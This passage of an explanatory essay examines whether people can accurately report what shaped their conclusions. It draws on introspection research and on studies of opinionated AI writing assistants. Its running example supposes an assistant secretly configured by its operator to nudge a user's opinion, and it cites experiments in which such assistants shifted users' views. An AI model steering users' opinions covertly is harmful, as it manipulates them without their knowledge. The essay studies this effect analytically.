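# Whether people can say where their conclusions came from when an external system shapes their reasoning

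## What a person reports when asked why they believe something

People often explain their opinions to one another, as when a juror tells the others why she doubts a witness or a patient tells his doctor why he prefers one treatment to another. A source report is a person's own statement about where their conclusion came from or what produced it. Psychologists test these reports in experiments where they already know what produced the conclusion, and philosophers ask what it takes for a belief to rest on one reason rather than another. Source reports matter in practice because so much reasoning now involves an external system, meaning anything outside the person that supplies or steers steps of their reasoning, such as an adviser, a ranked list of search results or an AI assistant. The person's report is often the only evidence of whether the system made a difference.

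In an invented case, Ines has no settled view on whether her city should charge drivers to enter the centre. She writes a short essay on the question in a text editor with a built-in AI assistant, which offers to finish her sentences whenever she pauses. She doesn't know that its operator has set it up to favour the charge. She accepts a few suggestions and deletes others. After one about traffic fumes near schools, she writes a paragraph of her own about her nephew's asthma. By the end she favours the charge. When a researcher asks whether the assistant affected her opinion, she answers that it didn't, that she supports the charge because children near main roads breathe dirty air, and that she rejected every suggestion she disagreed with.

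Real participants give very similar answers. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people immediately after each had written about social media with an opinionated assistant, and replayed the writing session on screen while they talked. One participant, P7, denied any influence, explaining, "Because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." This is weak evidence for the denial, because the suggestions P7 kept, or merely read, could still have had an effect.

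### Four claims in one answer

Ines's answer sounds like a single statement, but a listener could take it to make any of four claims.

A claim about origin concerns who first produced an idea. In Ines's essay, the assistant contributed the point about fumes near schools and Ines contributed the detail about the nephew, so the same claim about origin can be true of one sentence and false of the next.

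A factor influenced a person's conclusion if, without it, they would have concluded differently or with different confidence. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) expresses this idea in the notation of potential outcomes. Y(1) is the attitude a person would express after meeting some piece of information, Y(0) is the attitude the same person would express without it, and the influence on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Ines has met the assistant's suggestions, so anyone can observe her Y(1) by asking her opinion. Nobody, including Ines, can observe her Y(0), so she has to guess it. Some such guesses are safe, such as how a skydiver would have fared without the parachute (Graham and Coppock's example). Past attitudes are harder to guess because people tend to remember them as closer to their present ones than they were.

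Weight is how much each consideration counted. Ines might say that children's health counted for a great deal and the cost to commuters for very little. She could name both considerations correctly and still be wrong about how much each counted. Considerations against the conclusion also have weight, but a list of reasons for the conclusion will usually leave them out.

Finally, she reports her reason, which is what she takes to support the conclusion. She can report this reliably, because she does think that cleaner air is a reason for the charge.

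So if she would have opposed the charge or stayed undecided without the assistant, she can be right about her reason and still be wrong to deny that the assistant influenced her. If another argument would have led her to support the charge anyway, she is right that the assistant didn't influence which side she took, but she would be wrong to claim that she thought of the school argument herself. And if the assistant only repeated a point she had already typed, but seeing it in polished prose made her surer of it, the idea was hers and the assistant still influenced her.

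In the interviews, P4 already shared the critical assistant's view of social media, but said of the essay, "I probably would've given a different reason why its harmful." If P4 is right, the assistant changed the essay's argument but not its conclusion. Two people in this position might answer a question about "influence" differently if it doesn't specify whether it means their conclusion or their reasons.

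People may answer a different question from the one they were asked, even when the question is specific. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a polling firm asked 575 registered voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. In the poll, 29% answered "more likely" and 38% "less likely". Graham and Coppock doubt that the allegations gained Moore much support. They think voters who answered "more likely" were mostly saying that they supported him anyway. They call this response substitution, where people who are asked how much their attitude changed instead report how strongly they hold it. When some respondents could state their level of support first, they exaggerated the change substantially less.

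Graham and Coppock's alternative to the usual "more or less likely" question is to ask people for their present opinion and then what it would have been without the information. They compared both kinds of question with randomized experiments. According to the *Errata* to their paper, the usual wording gave an average effect in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons, against 3 of 20 for the alternative. The alternative still yields only what people believe they would have thought, but it gets them to address the information's influence, which the usual wording often fails to do.

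### Causes and reasons

Ines was not mistaken to leave the assistant out of her explanation if she was giving her reason for her belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which someone acts, and an explanatory reason explains why they acted, even if it neither favoured the act nor motivated them. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so he has no normative reason to kill her. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. An earlier edition of the entry adds that his jealousy also explains the killing, though he does not treat it as a reason to kill her.

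The entry deals with action, but the distinction also applies to belief. Someone giving a reason talks about the world. Othello, deliberating, thinks about what Desdemona has done, not about his own state of mind or Iago's methods. Ines talks about air and children. The fact that a piece of software proposed the sentence would be a poor argument for charging drivers, and she is right not to offer it. Her silence about the assistant is therefore almost no evidence of whether it influenced her.

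But if a person treats the system as an authority, its advice is a reason to believe the conclusion as well as a cause of that belief. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants, P1, thought the suggestions read like the work of someone who had researched the topic, and began to believe them for that reason. If Ines had thought the same about her assistant's suggestions, an honest list of her reasons would have had to include the assistant.

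A person can also have a reason and not act on it. The *Reasons for Action* entry describes someone who has two reasons to vacuum the house early, lack of time later and the pleasure of annoying an inconsiderate neighbour, but is moved by only one. The philosopher Donald Davidson made this point central to his argument that the reasons for which we act cause what we do, since something must distinguish the reason that moved the person from the one that was merely available. So when Ines says "I believe it because of the children", she may mean only that she takes the children's health to support the charge, or she may mean that this thought produced or maintains her belief. The second meaning includes a claim about influence, and she can be wrong about that even if she is right about the first.

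### What started a belief and what sustains it

Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most accounts require the reason to cause the belief, but causing a belief is not enough to make something its basis. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, a man sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helps cause that belief but is not evidence for it. Similarly, an assistant whose suggestions irritate a writer into taking the other side has influenced the conclusion without supplying anything the writer would call a reason.

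Some causes create a belief, and others sustain it afterwards. Most people cannot remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, but they still believe it after the original cause has gone. People also sometimes form a belief first and find a reason for it later.

Suppose that a month after the essay, Ines reads a careful study of asthma and road traffic that would now be enough on its own to keep her in favour of the charge. "Why do you believe it?" and "How did you come to believe it?" now have different correct answers. She would keep her opinion even if she learned that the assistant had been biased and discounted everything it had suggested, but she might never have formed that opinion without the assistant. Her statement that her view doesn't depend on the assistant is therefore true of the present but may be false of the past, so a researcher studying influence has to specify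 which time the question is about.

Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer is an extreme example of the gap between the reasons a person can give for a belief and what makes them hold it. Because of a card reading, the lawyer believes that his client is innocent of the last of eight murders. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. He recognizes that it is sound, but like everyone else he badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been caught, and the argument alone could never have overcome that wish. He continues to believe in his client's innocence only because of the cards. If he recites the argument in court, he accurately describes the support for his conclusion but misleads his listeners about why he believes it. Philosophers disagree about whether his belief is justified, which is a separate question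 from whether his report is accurate.

The counterfactual definition of influence gives an awkward result when two considerations are each enough to produce a belief. Removing either one alone would leave the person on the same side, so by this definition neither influenced which side they took. The clause about confidence handles some of these cases, since a second sufficient ground may make a person surer, but not all of them. The definition is still the useful one for judging source reports, because it is the one that experiments can measure.

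### How a researcher can know the true source

Researchers can call a source report false only if they know the true source independently of the person who gave the report. How they learn it depends on which of the four claims they are checking.

The standard way to measure influence is to randomly assign people to write with the assistant or alone. With enough people, the two groups will be alike in prior opinions, education, mood and everything else apart from the assistant, so a difference in their conclusions measures its average effect. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind with 1,506 people in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. The opinionated assistant shifted both what people wrote and how they answered a later survey. The control group provides an estimate of the average Y(0), but it can't show what Ines herself would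 have concluded without help.

Origin is easier to establish for one individual if the software keeps a log. The platform used in these studies records keystrokes, cursor movements, every suggestion that appears, and whether the writer accepts, edits or ignores it. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 of the logged sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took on average about 31% of their essay text from it. The suggestions were also linked to what people typed themselves. Writers who had seen at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing something of their own about it as writers who had seen none. In such a log, Ines's paragraph about her nephew would appear as entirely her own words, on a subject the assistant had raised a moment earlier.

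That figure is hard to interpret because the assistant based its suggestions partly on what the writer had already typed, so a person who was already heading towards a topic was also more likely to receive suggestions about it. Bhat and colleagues say that their work is not strictly causal. Keystroke logs also don't record what a writer was thinking before typing, so they cannot confirm or refute P7's report that the assistant's text ran along the lines of what P7 was already thinking.

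Measuring the weight someone gives each consideration requires many judgements from the same person. A researcher could ask Ines to rate sixty versions of the charge that differ in price, expected gain in air quality and whether residents are exempt. The researcher could then put these features on a common scale and fit a statistical model that predicts her ratings from them. The size of each coefficient estimates how much that feature counted, and can be compared with the weight she says she gave it. This works only if the features vary independently. If every low-priced scheme also exempts residents, no model can separate the effect of the price from the effect of the exemption. The result describes a pattern across all sixty ratings and depends on the form of the model, which usually adds up the effects of the features.

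None of these methods tests the modest claim that a person considers something a reason for a belief. If Ines says she considers cleaner air a reason in favor of the charge, her sincere word is close to the best evidence available that she does.

### Supplementing and steering

The logs are also useful for distinguishing between supplementing and steering, a distinction people draw when they defend their independence. An external system supplements someone's reasoning when it adds material they can inspect, and steers it when it changes their conclusion, whether or not they notice. One suggestion can do both. If Ines reads a good argument that is new to her, checks it and finds it convincing, the argument both supplements and steers her reasoning, which isn't necessarily a problem.

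Ines's defence is that she read each suggestion and kept only what she agreed with. That fairly describes supplementing, but the assistant could still have steered her, because she never saw what an assistant with the opposite bias would have suggested. Bhat and colleagues make this point about their participants, who could reject any idea but couldn't choose which ideas appeared. With the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text. The positive assistant's suggestions focused heavily on global connectivity. A writer could agree with every sentence on either list, so checking each suggestion does little to correct a one-sided selection of true ones, though it does protect against false or unwelcome ones.

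### How many denials must be false

Random assignment can show that some people in Ines's position must have been influenced, but not whether Ines herself was. Simple arithmetic then gives a minimum number of false denials, which are statements that a factor had no influence when it did.

Suppose a researcher gives the assistant to a randomly chosen half of a large group. 60% of its users end up agreeing with the side it favours, compared with 40% of the control group. Each person belongs to one of four types, depending on whether they would agree with that side if they had the assistant and whether they would agree without it.

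| With the assistant | Without it | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | a |
| agrees | disagrees | m (moved towards its side) |
| disagrees | agrees | w (moved away from it) |
| disagrees | disagrees | n |

The users who agree are in the top two rows, so a + m = 60%. The people in the control group who agree are those who would do so without help, so a + w = 40%. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m = 20% + w. Since w cannot be negative, m is at least 20%, which means at least a fifth of users agree with the assistant's side and would not have done so without it.

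Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove the general result and show that nobody can tighten the limits without further assumptions. They also give the upper limit, which here is 60%, because the people who moved towards the assistant's side cannot outnumber those who ended up on it. The share is exactly 20% only if nobody moved the other way, a condition they call monotonicity. That looks doubtful for writing assistants, because two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed, P5 and P12, said that suggestions they disliked made them want to argue back.

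Suppose that only 5% of users admit that the assistant influenced them. Even if it did move all of them, they account for only 5 of the 20 percentage points, so at least 15% of users moved towards the assistant's side and did not admit it. If everyone had to answer yes or no, these users falsely denied being influenced, and they make up at least 15 of every 95 denials, or about 16%. If the questionnaire also offered "don't know", the researcher must subtract the people who chose it from the 15%, because they did not deny being influenced.

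The true number of false denials could be far higher. The same percentages would also result if a and n were both zero and every user ended up on the opposite side from where they would otherwise have been, which would make all 95 denials false. Nobody would expect this, but the figures alone can't rule it out. They also leave out users who would have agreed anyway but became more certain because of the assistant, even though those users count as influenced. If 25% of users admitted influence, the bound would fall below zero, and the researcher could not show that even one denial was false.

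The derivation assumes random assignment. If people had chosen whether to use the assistant, those already inclined to its side might have been more likely to use it, and the 20-point gap could exist even if no one had changed their view. The derivation also ignores sampling error. With 400 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a 20-point difference runs from about 13 to 27 points. At the low end, the minimum share of unadmitted influence drops from 15% to roughly 8%, before allowing for error in the 5%.

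The calculation doesn't identify which users the assistant swayed. Of every 60 users who agree with the assistant's side, at least 20 and possibly all 60 would not have agreed without it. We know only that Ines used the assistant and came to agree with it, so the probability that it made the difference is between one third and one. Tian and Pearl note that courts facing the same problem with harmful exposures have often asked whether the exposure more than doubles the rate of the outcome, because if it does, it is more likely than not to have caused the outcome in a given case. Here the rate rises from 40% to 60%, a factor of 1.5, so by that rule a court would not find that the assistant had changed Ines's mind, though it may well have.

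## The argument that people infer their reasons instead of observing them

Ines may be able to look back at her own thinking and see what led her to support the charge. Psychologists call this first-person awareness of a mental process introspective access. She may instead infer what the process must have been from her behaviour or from general beliefs about people. The best-known argument that people mostly infer their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They reviewed earlier experiments, added several small ones of their own, and concluded that people have little or no direct access to higher mental processes such as judging, choosing and solving problems.

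Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People often fail to report things that did influence them.
2. They also report influences that had no effect.
3. Their reports match the guesses of outsiders who have only read a description of the situation.
4. So both groups get their answers from the same place, a stock of shared theories about what plausibly causes what.

Nisbett and Wilson illustrate the conclusion with a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect he asked himself why people enjoy parties, found the obvious answer, and checked only that his six worst enemies hadn't been in the room. He knows more than an outsider because he knows who his enemies are, but he hasn't observed the guests causing his enjoyment.

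An inferred explanation can still be right. If a stranger hits someone, the victim will correctly name the blow as the reason for disliking the stranger, and anyone who heard the story would give the same reason. Nisbett and Wilson therefore expect accurate reports when the real influence comes easily to mind and seems a plausible cause, and when there are few other plausible candidates. They expect errors when the real influence is something hardly anyone would think of as a reason, such as the order in which a person looked at things.

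### Influences that people miss

In the stocking study, 52 passers-by took part in what they believed was a consumer survey. They looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was of the best quality, and explained their choice. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it might have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried look. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect by accident while trying unsuccessfully to influence people with the smell of the garments. They found a similar preference for items on the right among 378 people who judged four different nightgowns.

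The method of the previous section gives a minimum for how many of the stocking denials were false. If position had made no difference, about a quarter of the people would have picked each pair. The article doesn't report the share for each position, but the most even split that fits the four-to-one ratio is 10% for the left-most pair, 25% for each of the middle pairs and 40% for the right-most. Getting from an even split to this one means moving 15% of people from the left-most pair to the right-most, so position changed the choice of at least about that many, or eight of the 52. If all 52 denied that position affected them, at least eight denials were false and as many as 44 could have been true.

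Even the 15% figure is imprecise. By the same measure, 52 people choosing at random would typically differ from an even split by about 10 percentage points. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may often have been right that something else influenced them more than the factor under study, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

The reasons people give in such a situation are a clearer sign of error than the denials. A shopper who says she chose her pair for its finer weave is naming a difference that doesn't exist. But she may well have perceived one, and if so, her report of what she was thinking is accurate.

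The review also describes an experiment by Goethals and Reckman that is closer to Ines's case because it deals with opinions. They recorded high school students' views on 30 social issues, including busing children to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, warning that the answers would be checked against the earlier questionnaire. Students who hadn't been in a discussion remembered well, but those who had favoured busing before their discussion recalled, on average, having opposed it. None of them said that the discussion had changed their position, although several said that it had broadened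 their awareness of the issues or supported what they already thought.

These students could hardly have reported that the discussion had changed their minds, because to notice the change they would have needed to remember that they had held a different opinion.

### What memory can explain

The same possibility arises with Norman Maier's 1931 two-string experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson rely on heavily. Two cords hung from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. Participants had to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most people quickly found solutions such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and Maier then told them to do it a different way. He was interested in one particular solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord, swing it like a pendulum and catch it while holding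 the other.

After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords in motion as he wandered about the room. They typically started to build the pendulum within 45 seconds. When he asked how the idea had come to them, one person said, "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

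K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's general account of verbal reports can explain many of these failures without denying introspective access. According to MacCoun's (1983) summary in *In Search of Introspection*, people can report what is currently in short-term memory, the small store of information they are working with. When they think aloud, they say what is there. Later, they can report only what they stored in long-term memory and can retrieve. Maier's participants had to find a weight, tie it to one cord, set it swinging, run to the other cord and wait before they heard his question. They could easily have forgotten a glimpse of a moving cord by then.

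Forgetting explains why people left out the real hint, but it explains less well what happened when Maier first showed some participants a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord. He had established that this didn't help anyone solve the problem. Yet everyone who saw both hints credited the useless one and denied that the moving cord had helped. They remembered the earlier event and not the later one, the reverse of what simple forgetting would produce. Nisbett and Wilson argue that a weight on a cord looks more like the solution, and so seems a more likely source of it. Someone twirling a weight is also more memorable than someone brushing past a cord, so memory may have contributed too.

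Forgetting is an even less likely explanation in their word-association experiment, where students remembered the cues but had little idea of their effect. The researchers had 81 students memorise word pairs, some chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the cues doubled the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%, so at least half of those answers depended on the cue. Nearly all of the students could still recall nearly all of the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. For some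 answers nobody reported an effect, while for others far more students reported one than the researchers estimated had been influenced.

Ericsson and Simon would not have expected these reports to be reliable. According to Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, Ericsson and Simon warn against trusting any report people give after the event, because people may forget or fabricate. They also warn against asking people to explain their thoughts instead of stating them. They defend thinking aloud during a task, provided that the thoughts are already in words and the task doesn't overload short-term memory. Under those conditions, they say, talking shouldn't change the thinking.

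Russo and colleagues tested this with 24 students, who solved anagrams, chose between pairs of gambles, completed visual patterns and added three three-digit numbers in their heads. Each student did one of these four tasks in silence and another while thinking aloud. For the other two, they worked silently and reported their thoughts immediately after each problem, with the help of the original problem, their answer or a replay of their eye movements.

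Thinking aloud lowered accuracy in mental addition by 14 percentage points. Ericsson and Simon's account allows for this, since carrying partial sums leaves little memory for talking. But thinking aloud also raised accuracy by 20 points in choosing between gambles, a task that met their conditions. It made no reliable difference to accuracy in anagrams and visual patterns. Although the students gave their later reports within moments of finishing, those reports showed substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks when judged against the think-aloud reports.

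This defence of introspection concedes most of what Nisbett and Wilson claim about source reports. Ines gave hers after she had finished the essay, and she was explaining her opinion. A recording of her thinking aloud while she wrote would be better evidence of what passed through her mind, but thinking aloud might have changed how she wrote, and it would not necessarily have made her explanation more accurate. MacCoun had people judge 32 others from lists of traits and then report what had influenced them. Their reports showed some accuracy, but he found no significant improvement among those who had thought aloud.

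### Influences that had no effect

Nisbett and Wilson also found that people reported influences that seem not to have existed. In one study, 152 students read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's filthy crib, which changed the average rating of the story's emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said that it had increased the impact. Students whose version lacked the passage were shown it afterwards and predicted much the same effect.

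An influence that raised some readers' ratings and lowered others', leaving the average about the same, probably doesn't explain these reports. If the passage had raised the ratings of 86% of readers by one point each, the other 14% would have had to lower theirs by more than five points each to keep the average within a tenth of a point. The passage may still have increased the story's impact by too little to change anyone's rating. The students may also have been answering a different question, as voters do when pollsters ask whether a scandal changed their support. When asked whether the description of the crib added to the story's impact, they may simply have reported that it is distressing.

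Another 90 students watched a short documentary, some with a power saw running in the corridor and some with the projector out of focus. Neither disturbance detectably changed their ratings of the film. The experimenter then apologised for the conditions and asked whether the noise or poor focus had affected each rating. Of the students who had heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

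An apology followed by that question suggests to participants that the answer should be yes. Psychologists call hints about what the researcher expects demand characteristics. Nisbett and Wilson allow that these hints may have contributed to their results on factors that had no effect. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) goes further and concludes that Nisbett and Wilson's evidence for their thesis doesn't hold up under this kind of analysis. In the film study, the pressure can't have been overwhelming, because the students who watched the blurred picture received the same apology and only 27% of them blamed the focus. Most correctly said that it hadn't mattered.

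These studies do not show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admit, however, that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would matter. Most of the factors they thought would influence people had no effect, and many that they had dismissed did have one. Their training as psychologists apparently did not help them, which fits their suspicion that everyone was guessing.

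### Answers that match an outsider's guess

The premise about outsiders takes the argument beyond the claim that people make mistakes. If Ines's account of her own reasons is no better than a stranger's guess, she could have produced it without any special view of her own mind. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has a general description of the same situation.

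Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They independently varied five things: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, as having superb academic credentials, as having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and as having been in a serious car accident, and whether readers were told they would meet her. The readers rated how much they liked her, how sympathetic she would be to clients' problems, how intelligent she was and how flexible she would be, and then reported how each detail had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked that person.

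Nisbett and Bellows calculated each detail's real effect by comparing the average ratings of readers who had received it with those of readers who hadn't. They then correlated the readers' average reports with the real effects and with the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

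| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The row for intelligence is consistent with both explanations. Everyone knows that good grades make a person seem clever, so a reader could have reached the right answer by observing her own mind or by relying on that knowledge, and the observers did just as well (.98). The other rows are harder to reconcile with introspective access. Readers were wrong about what had affected their liking for the applicant, and observers who knew almost nothing about her made similar mistakes. If the readers had been observing their own minds, it would be odd for their mistakes to match strangers' guesses.

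The correlations are imprecise because each is based on only five pairs of numbers, one for each detail. With so few pairs, a correlation of .14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.85 to .9.

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected to the use of averages. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half of the readers like the applicant more and half like her less, and all of them report their reactions correctly. The average report is then "no effect". An observer who guesses that the coffee wouldn't matter will match that average perfectly, even though each reader knew something about their own reaction that the observer didn't.

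Smith and Miller obtained the data from Nisbett and Bellows and compared each reader's reports with her own ratings. Readers who said that a detail had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings when the detail was present. The correlations were small but statistically significant, and Smith and Miller took them as clear evidence of access, which is a stronger conclusion than the correlations support. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody knew what her rating would have been without the coffee. A reader who remembered rating the applicant highly could also infer that the favourable details must have impressed her, without having observed their effect.

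Later researchers addressed the first of these problems by having each person make many judgements. In an experiment by Peter White, which MacCoun describes, participants rated 32 fictitious people from short descriptions and reported how much each item had affected their ratings. White compared each participant's reports with the pattern in that participant's own ratings. People who reported straight after each rating were more accurate about most of the traits than people who reported a week later. When White averaged across participants, as Nisbett and Bellows had done, this advantage disappeared. Wright and Rip had 140 high school students and their parents rank 32 hypothetical colleges. Each person described what had mattered in their own ranking better than the rest of the family could.

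In 1980 Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross objected to designs of this kind in general because they give participants extra evidence. Someone who has ranked 32 colleges can notice, as an onlooker could, that they keep ranking the cheap ones highest, and report the pattern as if they had found it by introspection. Nisbett and Ross added that people rarely face such a series in ordinary life. Someone might meet a warm Belgian psychology teacher or a cold one, but not two who differ only in warmth. The objection would be much weaker if people still did better than outsiders who had seen all their choices, but Wright and Rip instead compared people with relatives who knew them well.

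Making many judgements doesn't guarantee that people can accurately report what influenced them either. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. When the women later estimated how much each factor had affected their mood, their answers differed widely from the weights in a statistical model of their diaries. Outsiders' estimates were almost identical to the women's. Wilson and two colleagues got similar results when they analysed each person separately, so averaging across people doesn't fully explain the findings. These results may differ from White's because the women had to look back over two months of changing moods, whereas White's participants had just read a few items on a page.

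### From matching answers to shared theories

Even if people's explanations always matched those of outsiders, it wouldn't follow that people have no introspective access. They may have some but not use it, because reciting a familiar explanation is less work than recalling what happened.

Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, give more direct evidence that people use shared theories. They repeated part of the job-applicant study with 96 business students, varying the academic record, the coffee and the accident in the applicant's file. They told half of the students to form an overall impression of the applicant and the other half to memorise as many details as possible. The students judged how nice, intelligent, flexible and sensitive she was only afterwards.

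Among students who had formed an impression, reports of what had influenced them correlated only weakly with the real effects (.25 across the twelve combinations of detail and judgement). The correlation was .97 among students who had memorised the file.

The two groups gave much the same reports (.85), which suggests that memorising had not given the second group better access to their own thinking, even though they still had the details in mind. Their judgements did differ. Students forming an impression, for instance, found the applicant who had spilled coffee nicer than the memorisers did (5.1 against 4.3 on a scale from −8 to +8). The impression group's reports described the memorisers' judgements well (.85), but not the impression group's own.

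Beauvois and Cambon propose that the memorisers formed no opinion while reading. When asked to judge, they worked one out from their beliefs about what such details mean, and they later drew on the same beliefs to explain it. On this account, the memorisers' reports were accurate because they had actually reasoned in the way people think they reason. This supports Nisbett and Wilson's view that people infer their reasons instead of observing them. It also suggests that people who deliberately work out a conclusion from stated considerations may describe its basis well, whether or not they can observe their own minds.

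Smith and Miller's more basic objection was that the theory can't be proved false. A wrong report supports the theory, and if a report is right, Nisbett and Wilson can say that the person's causal theory happened to be correct. They can also say that an accurate report describes the content of thought, which they agree people can access, and not the process. On their account, the professor who remembered imagining monkeys was reporting an image, not the process that produced the solution. But they don't say where content ends and process begins, and as White pointed out, any process can be divided into smaller ones.

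The comparison with observers in the original 1977 article partly answers this complaint, because it gives the theory a test it could fail. If people consistently explained themselves better than outsiders could, Nisbett and Wilson would have to give up at least part of their claim. By the late 1980s, White had nevertheless decided that the original proposal was untestable, because researchers could not tell how much introspective access had contributed to a given report, or assume that more access would mean more accuracy. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) count 2,633 citations of Nisbett and Wilson's article by May 2006 but find no experimental programme still continuing its work. They responded by studying choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have been handed an option they didn't choose.

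In 1978, Wilson and Nisbett reported four experiments and concluded that research relying on people's accounts of why they acted may have little value as a guide to the real causes. Wilson later stated the claim more cautiously. In a 2004 review, *Self-Knowledge*, he and Dunn wrote that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness, including processes involved in perception, motor learning, personality, attitudes and self-esteem. This leaves more room for people to observe and report their thinking. But the list still includes attitudes, and Ines formed an attitude while she was writing.

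### Whether position is something one could introspect

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stocking study, accepts the results but denies that they discredit introspection. It argues that sceptics make two mistakes. First, they expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper object is the process itself. Second, they confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself and with looking back on a decision after making it.

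Nisbett and Wilson's own guess about the stockings could illustrate the first distinction. They suggest that people may have followed a shopper's habit of looking along the row from left to right and putting off a decision about the early items. Suppose a woman did this, thought that the last pair felt smoother, and chose it. She can describe all of that correctly. But she can't learn by attending to her thoughts that she would have preferred a different pair if it had come last, because that is a fact about a choice she never made. Her failure to report it isn't evidence that she was unaware of deciding.

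The charge about mechanisms is also partly fair. The interviewer asked shoppers about position after they had chosen, so their answers depended on memory and inference as well as on whatever they had noticed at the time. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their studies don't show that people could never be accurate. They say that showing this would require interrupting people in the middle of a decision, after telling them to pay close attention to their thinking or even training them to do so.

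But the shopper who says that position had no effect is making a claim about causes, and so is Ines when she says that the assistant didn't affect her opinion. If introspection reveals only the thoughts that passed through her mind, she needs other support for her denial, even if she describes those thoughts accurately.

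## How accurately people report the way they made a choice

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people often knew a good deal about how they had chosen, and more than outsiders who had seen all their choices. Wright and Rip's study of college rankings did not make this comparison.

### A hundred choices and a report

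In two of the studies, participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described both homes by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, which kept them from clicking through. Another study used real films, described by qualities such as plot and dialogue. At the end, participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The instructions told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't mention that they would have to describe it afterwards.

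Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which method they had used. To report their method, they read plain descriptions of three shortcuts and rated how well each matched what they had done. The first shortcut is to consider only one attribute. The second is to give equal weight to every attribute one cares about. The third is to consider which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much. People can combine some of these shortcuts or use none, which gives six possible methods.

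To check the reports, Morris and colleagues fitted statistical models to each person's choices. Suppose Ines takes part in a version with only three attributes, each scored from 0 to 1. Home A scores 0.9 for size, 0.2 for its kitchen and 0.3 for quiet. Home B scores 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6. If her weights for the three attributes are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, the homes are worth this much to her:

A: (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.91

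B: (0.8 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.80

She should lean towards A. If she counted all three attributes equally, with a weight of 1 each, A would be worth 1.4 and B 1.9, so she should lean towards B. Her choice is therefore weak evidence of how she is choosing. It is weak because nobody chooses with perfect consistency, which the models allow for by making the better option more probable instead of certain. But after 100 choices, the researchers can estimate which weights and which method best account for the whole series.

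Now suppose that Ines reports her weights slightly wrongly.

| Attribute | Weight in her choices | Weight she reports |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Quiet | 0.5 | 0.3 |

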